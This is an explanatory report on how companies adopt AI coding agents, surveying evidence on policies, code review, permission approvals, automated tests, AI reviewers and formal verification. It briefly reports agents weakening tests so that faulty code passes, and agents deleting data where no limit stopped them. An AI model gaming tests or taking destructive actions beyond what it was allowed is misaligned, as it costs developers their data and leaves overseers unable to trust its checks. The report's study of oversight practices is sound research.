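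One concern for developers is whether people feel responsible for code they didn't write. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students with ChatGPT regarded 45% of their submitted work as their own, compared with 81% for students without it. The Swedish company that Niemeijer studied holds developers responsible for everything they submit. If employees feel as those students did, such a rule makes them answer for a lot of code they don't consider theirs. Responsibility can also pass to colleagues. One Microsoft product manager described spending considerable effort improving the contributions of people who had clearly used AI without revising the result.

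### Pressure to use the tools

An objection to AI has little effect if an employee can't act on it. One Microsoft product manager wrote that staff had "no choice but to use GenAI at work", with no discussion of the ethics. In the study, 68% of managers said they encouraged their staff to use the tools, and one in four reported pressure from company leaders to increase use. Another respondent saw colleagues who feared for their jobs flooding channels with trivial AI projects to seem relevant. Microsoft sells these tools and wants its employees to be their first customers, so the pressure there may be stronger than elsewhere.

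This pressure to use AI isn't unique, though. Hale's article also describes developers using AI to keep their managers happy, and the company that He and colleagues studied had asked its engineers to double their output with AI. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 79% of respondents who were learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and Stack Overflow remarks that everyone is being told to get on board or be left behind.

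Employers can reasonably reply that companies have always chosen their staff's tools, and that few people consider it unethical to require a particular system for storing code. One Microsoft manager encouraged staff to try again after a few weeks if AI gave poor results, because the tools were improving quickly. Several product managers thought the real danger was losing out to colleagues who used AI well.

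That reply is weaker where the employee also answers for the tool's mistakes. A developer who must use an agent, merge twice as many changes and take the blame for any fault has responsibility without much control. Pressure to use the tools raises use and can also hide the other concerns, because a developer who objects to the training data but uses the tool under orders looks like any other adopter.

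Pressure can also come from colleagues who dislike AI. One product manager felt discouraged from using it by "anti-AI" teammates, and some teams still expected people to write up meetings by hand.

Another concern is who benefits from the time AI saves. In the Microsoft study, 81% of product managers who did not supervise others said AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort than before. They may have spent the saved time checking the output, or their managers may have given them more work.

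## Measures companies have taken and the evidence that they work

Companies have responded to these barriers with written policies, training, review rules, limits on agents, automated checks and, recently, machine-checked proofs. Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from developers' own accounts, and hardly anyone has compared teams that adopted a measure with similar teams that didn't. Even common safeguards can be weak in practice. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky agent actions, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

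### Policies and approved tools

Giray and colleagues put the share with written AI policies at 41%, close to the 40% in the survey by Gurgul and colleagues, but about three-quarters of Black Duck's respondents had some AI coding policy. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count as a policy.

Developers can be unsure of their company's position on AI even when it has a policy. In interviews for Google's 2025 DORA report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, developers repeatedly said they didn't know where their organisation stood. The researchers expect this to lead some people to use AI less than they could and others to use it in ways their company forbids. One interviewee's company had a policy, but it mostly covered which client information people could enter. Nobody had said whether using AI was welcome, so the interviewee held back, and didn't want to use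 it "in secret either".

Lists of approved tools don't always stop developers from using others. At the German software firm GMT, ChatGPT was the most-used tool although it wasn't on the list. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% of respondents used at least two agents and 74% at least three, and 39% reported hitting usage limits before finishing a task. A company that approves one agent with a tight limit may be encouraging unapproved use, because developers who reach the limit partway through a change have a reason to open another tool. However, about a third of the survey's respondents were freelancers or independent developers, who can choose their own tools.

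### What goes with better results

The strongest support for clear policies comes from the DORA research programme's AI capabilities model. After 78 interviews, the researchers picked 15 practices and conditions that might help teams get more from AI. They then tested these in a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*) and found that seven made a difference.

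The test looks for an interaction. Suppose that at firms with a clear policy, heavy AI users report being much more effective than light users, while at firms with a vague policy the two groups report about the same. The policy then goes with a larger benefit from AI, whatever the average benefit is. Google reports this kind of pattern for each of the seven:

| Practice or condition | Where it is strong, heavier AI use goes with |
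|---|---|
| Clear, well-known position on AI | Higher individual effectiveness and organisational performance, less friction |
| Good internal data | Higher organisational performance |
| AI tools connected to internal data | Higher individual effectiveness, better code |
| Frequent commits and frequent undoing of changes | Higher individual effectiveness (commits) and team performance (undoing) |
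| Small changes | Better products and less friction, but a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users' needs | Higher team performance |
| Good shared internal platforms | Higher organisational performance, but more friction |

Friction here means anything that gets in the way of a person's work. The focus on users is notable because heavier AI use was associated with worse performance in teams without it.

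Google's researchers call these results comparisons rather than effects because they can't be sure what causes what. They ran the survey once, and the same people rated both their company's practices and their own results. Well-run firms may have both better practices and better results, which could also explain Black Duck's figures on governance.

This is harder to untangle because the researchers' measure of AI adoption combined how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. People whose tools work well will trust them more, so the adoption score partly reflects good results they have already had. The programme also checked 15 candidates against several outcomes, so some patterns could appear by chance. The analysts guard against this by assuming at the start that any relationship is probably small.

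Two of the four questions behind Google's policy measure depend on the content of a company's position as well as its clarity. One covers how far people feel they are expected to use AI, and the other how far the company supports experimenting with it. A bank with a clear ban would score badly on both. Google, however, says the measure captures only clarity, so each organisation can choose its own position. The finding is therefore evidence for clear encouragement, but doesn't show much about whether clear restrictions help.

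The gains from AI itself are modest. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the 2025 results showed "not a huge improvement", but decidedly an improvement. Heavier AI use also goes with less stable releases. Google's analysts looked for signs that AI use reduced the harm from this instability, as it might if it let teams repair faults quickly, and found none.

### Training and staged rollouts

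Training has the least evidence behind it, although it is an obvious remedy for some of the problems developers report. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. One kept a file of standing instructions for the agent in the repository, called it the most important asset and said it had to be constantly improved. Another used the default mode and had not "messed around with the configurations too much". A short course could teach the second developer to keep such a file, but the interviews don't show whether the file improves the agent's code enough to justify the course.

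According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the DORA research programme's May 2026 report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months with a new tool, before output climbs. A company that evaluates a pilot after six weeks may be measuring this temporary dip.

Many companies start with a small group and expand. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, which sells business data, introduced Copilot to more than 400 developers in four phases. The developers accepted 33% of the tool's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, and satisfaction was 72%. If both rates cover the same suggestions, accepted suggestions were on average about half as long as rejected ones. This fits the complaint that longer output is harder to check.

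Rolling out in phases lets a company stop with little loss if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show what the tool achieved. ZoomInfo's figures, for example, describe people who had Copilot, without showing how they would have done without it. Early satisfaction may not last. InfoQ reports that in Atlassian's yearly survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI. Developers may have become more realistic, or may now spend more of the saved time on checking.

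### What reviewers check

Most companies already required a person to review each change, and they kept that rule when they adopted agents. Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that in August 2026 developers still used manual checks to decide what reached production, even though agents were among their top tools for writing and testing code. Half of the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues required extra human review for high-risk changes.

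These are the ways in which respondents checked an agent's code:

| Check | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Read the diff, the list of added and deleted lines | 56% |
| Work out the approach behind the change | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

Only about a fifth relied on a colleague, partly because many freelancers have none. The person who gave the agent the task is often the only one who looks closely at the result.

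Code review has become harder as output has grown. In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Chen and Stratton also found in company records that, after firms adopted agents, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

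Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that correcting an agent's code creates extra work. When a developer asks the agent to fix a mistake, it may change other parts too, so the developer has to read everything again. The developers also found it slow to read code they hadn't written, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. How much care they took depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

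Faced with more code than they could read, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The last shortcut makes checking weakest where the developer knows least. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

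Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because no one can follow everything an agent does. But the shortcuts can still let faults through, and the interviews didn't measure how many. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to check, so the problem has probably got worse as tasks have become longer.

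Smaller code changes are the usual remedy. Several of the interviewed developers split their work into pieces they could test separately, and the DORA research programme's results also favour small changes. Harvey (2026) argues in *AI is an Amplifier* that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. None of these studies measured how many more faults reviewers catch when changes are smaller.

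### Limits on what an agent may do

Reviewing the code doesn't cover everything an agent does. An agent may pause mid-task to request permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. If the command deletes a database, the finished code may not show it.

Besides requiring approval, 53% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues restricted what their agents could reach, and only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. The share who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

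People who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, were also less careful than others with six of the seven types of action.

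People who read diffs were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents show in advance what an action will change.

The survey also suggests that developers don't match an agent's freedom to the risk of the task. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Two people on the same team may therefore give an agent very different freedom on the same job. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards. These results are a good reason for teams to agree on permissions, though the survey doesn't test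 whether teams that do so have fewer accidents.

These figures have limitations. Approving without a close look can be sensible when an agent runs the same tests for the tenth time. The researchers didn't ask about lists of pre-approved commands. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. The respondents were mostly in the United States and were not a representative sample.

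Hard limits and undo periods, like those Replit and Railway introduced after their incidents, work even when nobody is paying attention. Developers seem to want more of them. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to restrict, observe or undo what agents do.

### Automated tests and AI reviewers

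Automated tests are the easiest check to repeat, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed them. Agents can also weaken the tests. For example, an agent that wrongly subtracts a discount after tax may write a test that expects the same wrong total.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues proposed making people fully responsible for the tests. If the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code, and AI could rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. But tests seldom cover misuse. According to DevOps Paradox, agents also copy what they find, so an agent that reads flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason, will write more of them.

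An AI reviewer is a model that reads a pull request and comments on it, often within minutes. A company can turn one on for everyone without anybody relying on it. Most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied received an AI review, but only 12% of respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues relied on another AI tool to review an agent's code.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. For example, if a person and an AI reviewer each miss 40% of faults, 16% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 40% do when they miss the same faults. The share is also 40% if the team drops human review because it has the AI reviewer.

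One interviewed developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This helps to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, but models are trained on much of the same public code, so they may make the same ones. The records from He and colleagues don't establish whether the practice works, because the amount of AI-written code and of human review changed over the same period.

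### Formal verification

Formal verification uses a proof, rather than a set of examples, to check software. A test of an online shop's checkout might try 20 baskets, whereas a proof shows that a stated property, such as "the total is never negative", holds for every basket the statement covers. Someone writes the property in a precise language, a person or a model writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. The checker rejects faulty proofs, so the team doesn't have to trust the proof's author. The team still has to read the stated property carefully, because the proof is useless if the property is the wrong one.

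Labour has been the main obstacle to formal software verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found.

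The proofs have definite limits. One set concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an openly published design. It shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That leaves several things uncovered:

- Larger inputs could still cause an error.
- The test programs run one task at a time, so the proof doesn't cover faults that arise when two tasks interfere with each other.
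- A company's product may use the library in ways the test programs don't.
- Code can avoid every memory error and still give the wrong answer.

The comparison with seL4 also makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, since the seL4 proof showed that the program does what its specification says, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. The project is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, and any company that uses one of these libraries benefits from the proofs and patches without doing the work itself.

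The hard part of verifying a company's own code is stating what the code should do. This is possible for a tax formula or a rule about who may open a file, but much harder for a page that customers should find easy to use. Verification therefore best suits small, critical parts of a system. There seem to be no figures on how many companies use it this way.

### Grading the evidence

Randomised trials have tested whether AI tools speed people up, but few if any have tested the safeguards that companies put around them. The best evidence for each measure looks like this:

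| Measure | How common | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and approved tools | About 40% to 75% | Clear encouragement goes with larger gains from AI | Self-report, correlation only |
| Training | Rare in the company interviews | None on its effects | Not studied |
| Extra human review of risky changes | 50% | Records show reviewers under strain | Rule itself not tested |
| Approval of agent actions | 63% | Developers often approve without a close look | Self-report, and discouraging |
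| Restricted access for agents | 53% | Incidents in which a missing limit let an agent delete data | Case reports, simple mechanism |
| Logs of agent actions | 20% | None on whether logs prevent harm | Not studied |
| Automated tests | 38% rely on them to review agents' code | Maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed | Compared with human judgement |
| AI reviewers | 12% rely on them; 84% of changes at one company | Company records that can't isolate their effect | Not tested separately |
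| Formal verification | Unknown | Machine-checked proofs | Certain for the stated property, effect on companies not studied |

Most of the percentages come from the survey by Wu and colleagues, whose respondents all used agents, so these figures don't show how common the measures are among software teams in general.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that hadn't yet started. Researchers could study AI reviewers or review rules in the same way if they knew when each firm introduced them. A large company could run a cleaner test by introducing a measure first in a randomly chosen half of its teams.

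Such a test needs many code changes. Suppose 5% of changes cause a problem and the company hopes to cut that to 4%. The test would need about 6,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is three months' work for 56 developers per group, if each merges 40 changes a month. The real number would be higher, because changes by the same team tend to succeed or fail together. A company with a few hundred developers could manage this within a year, but a start-up with three engineers would have to rely on other companies' results.
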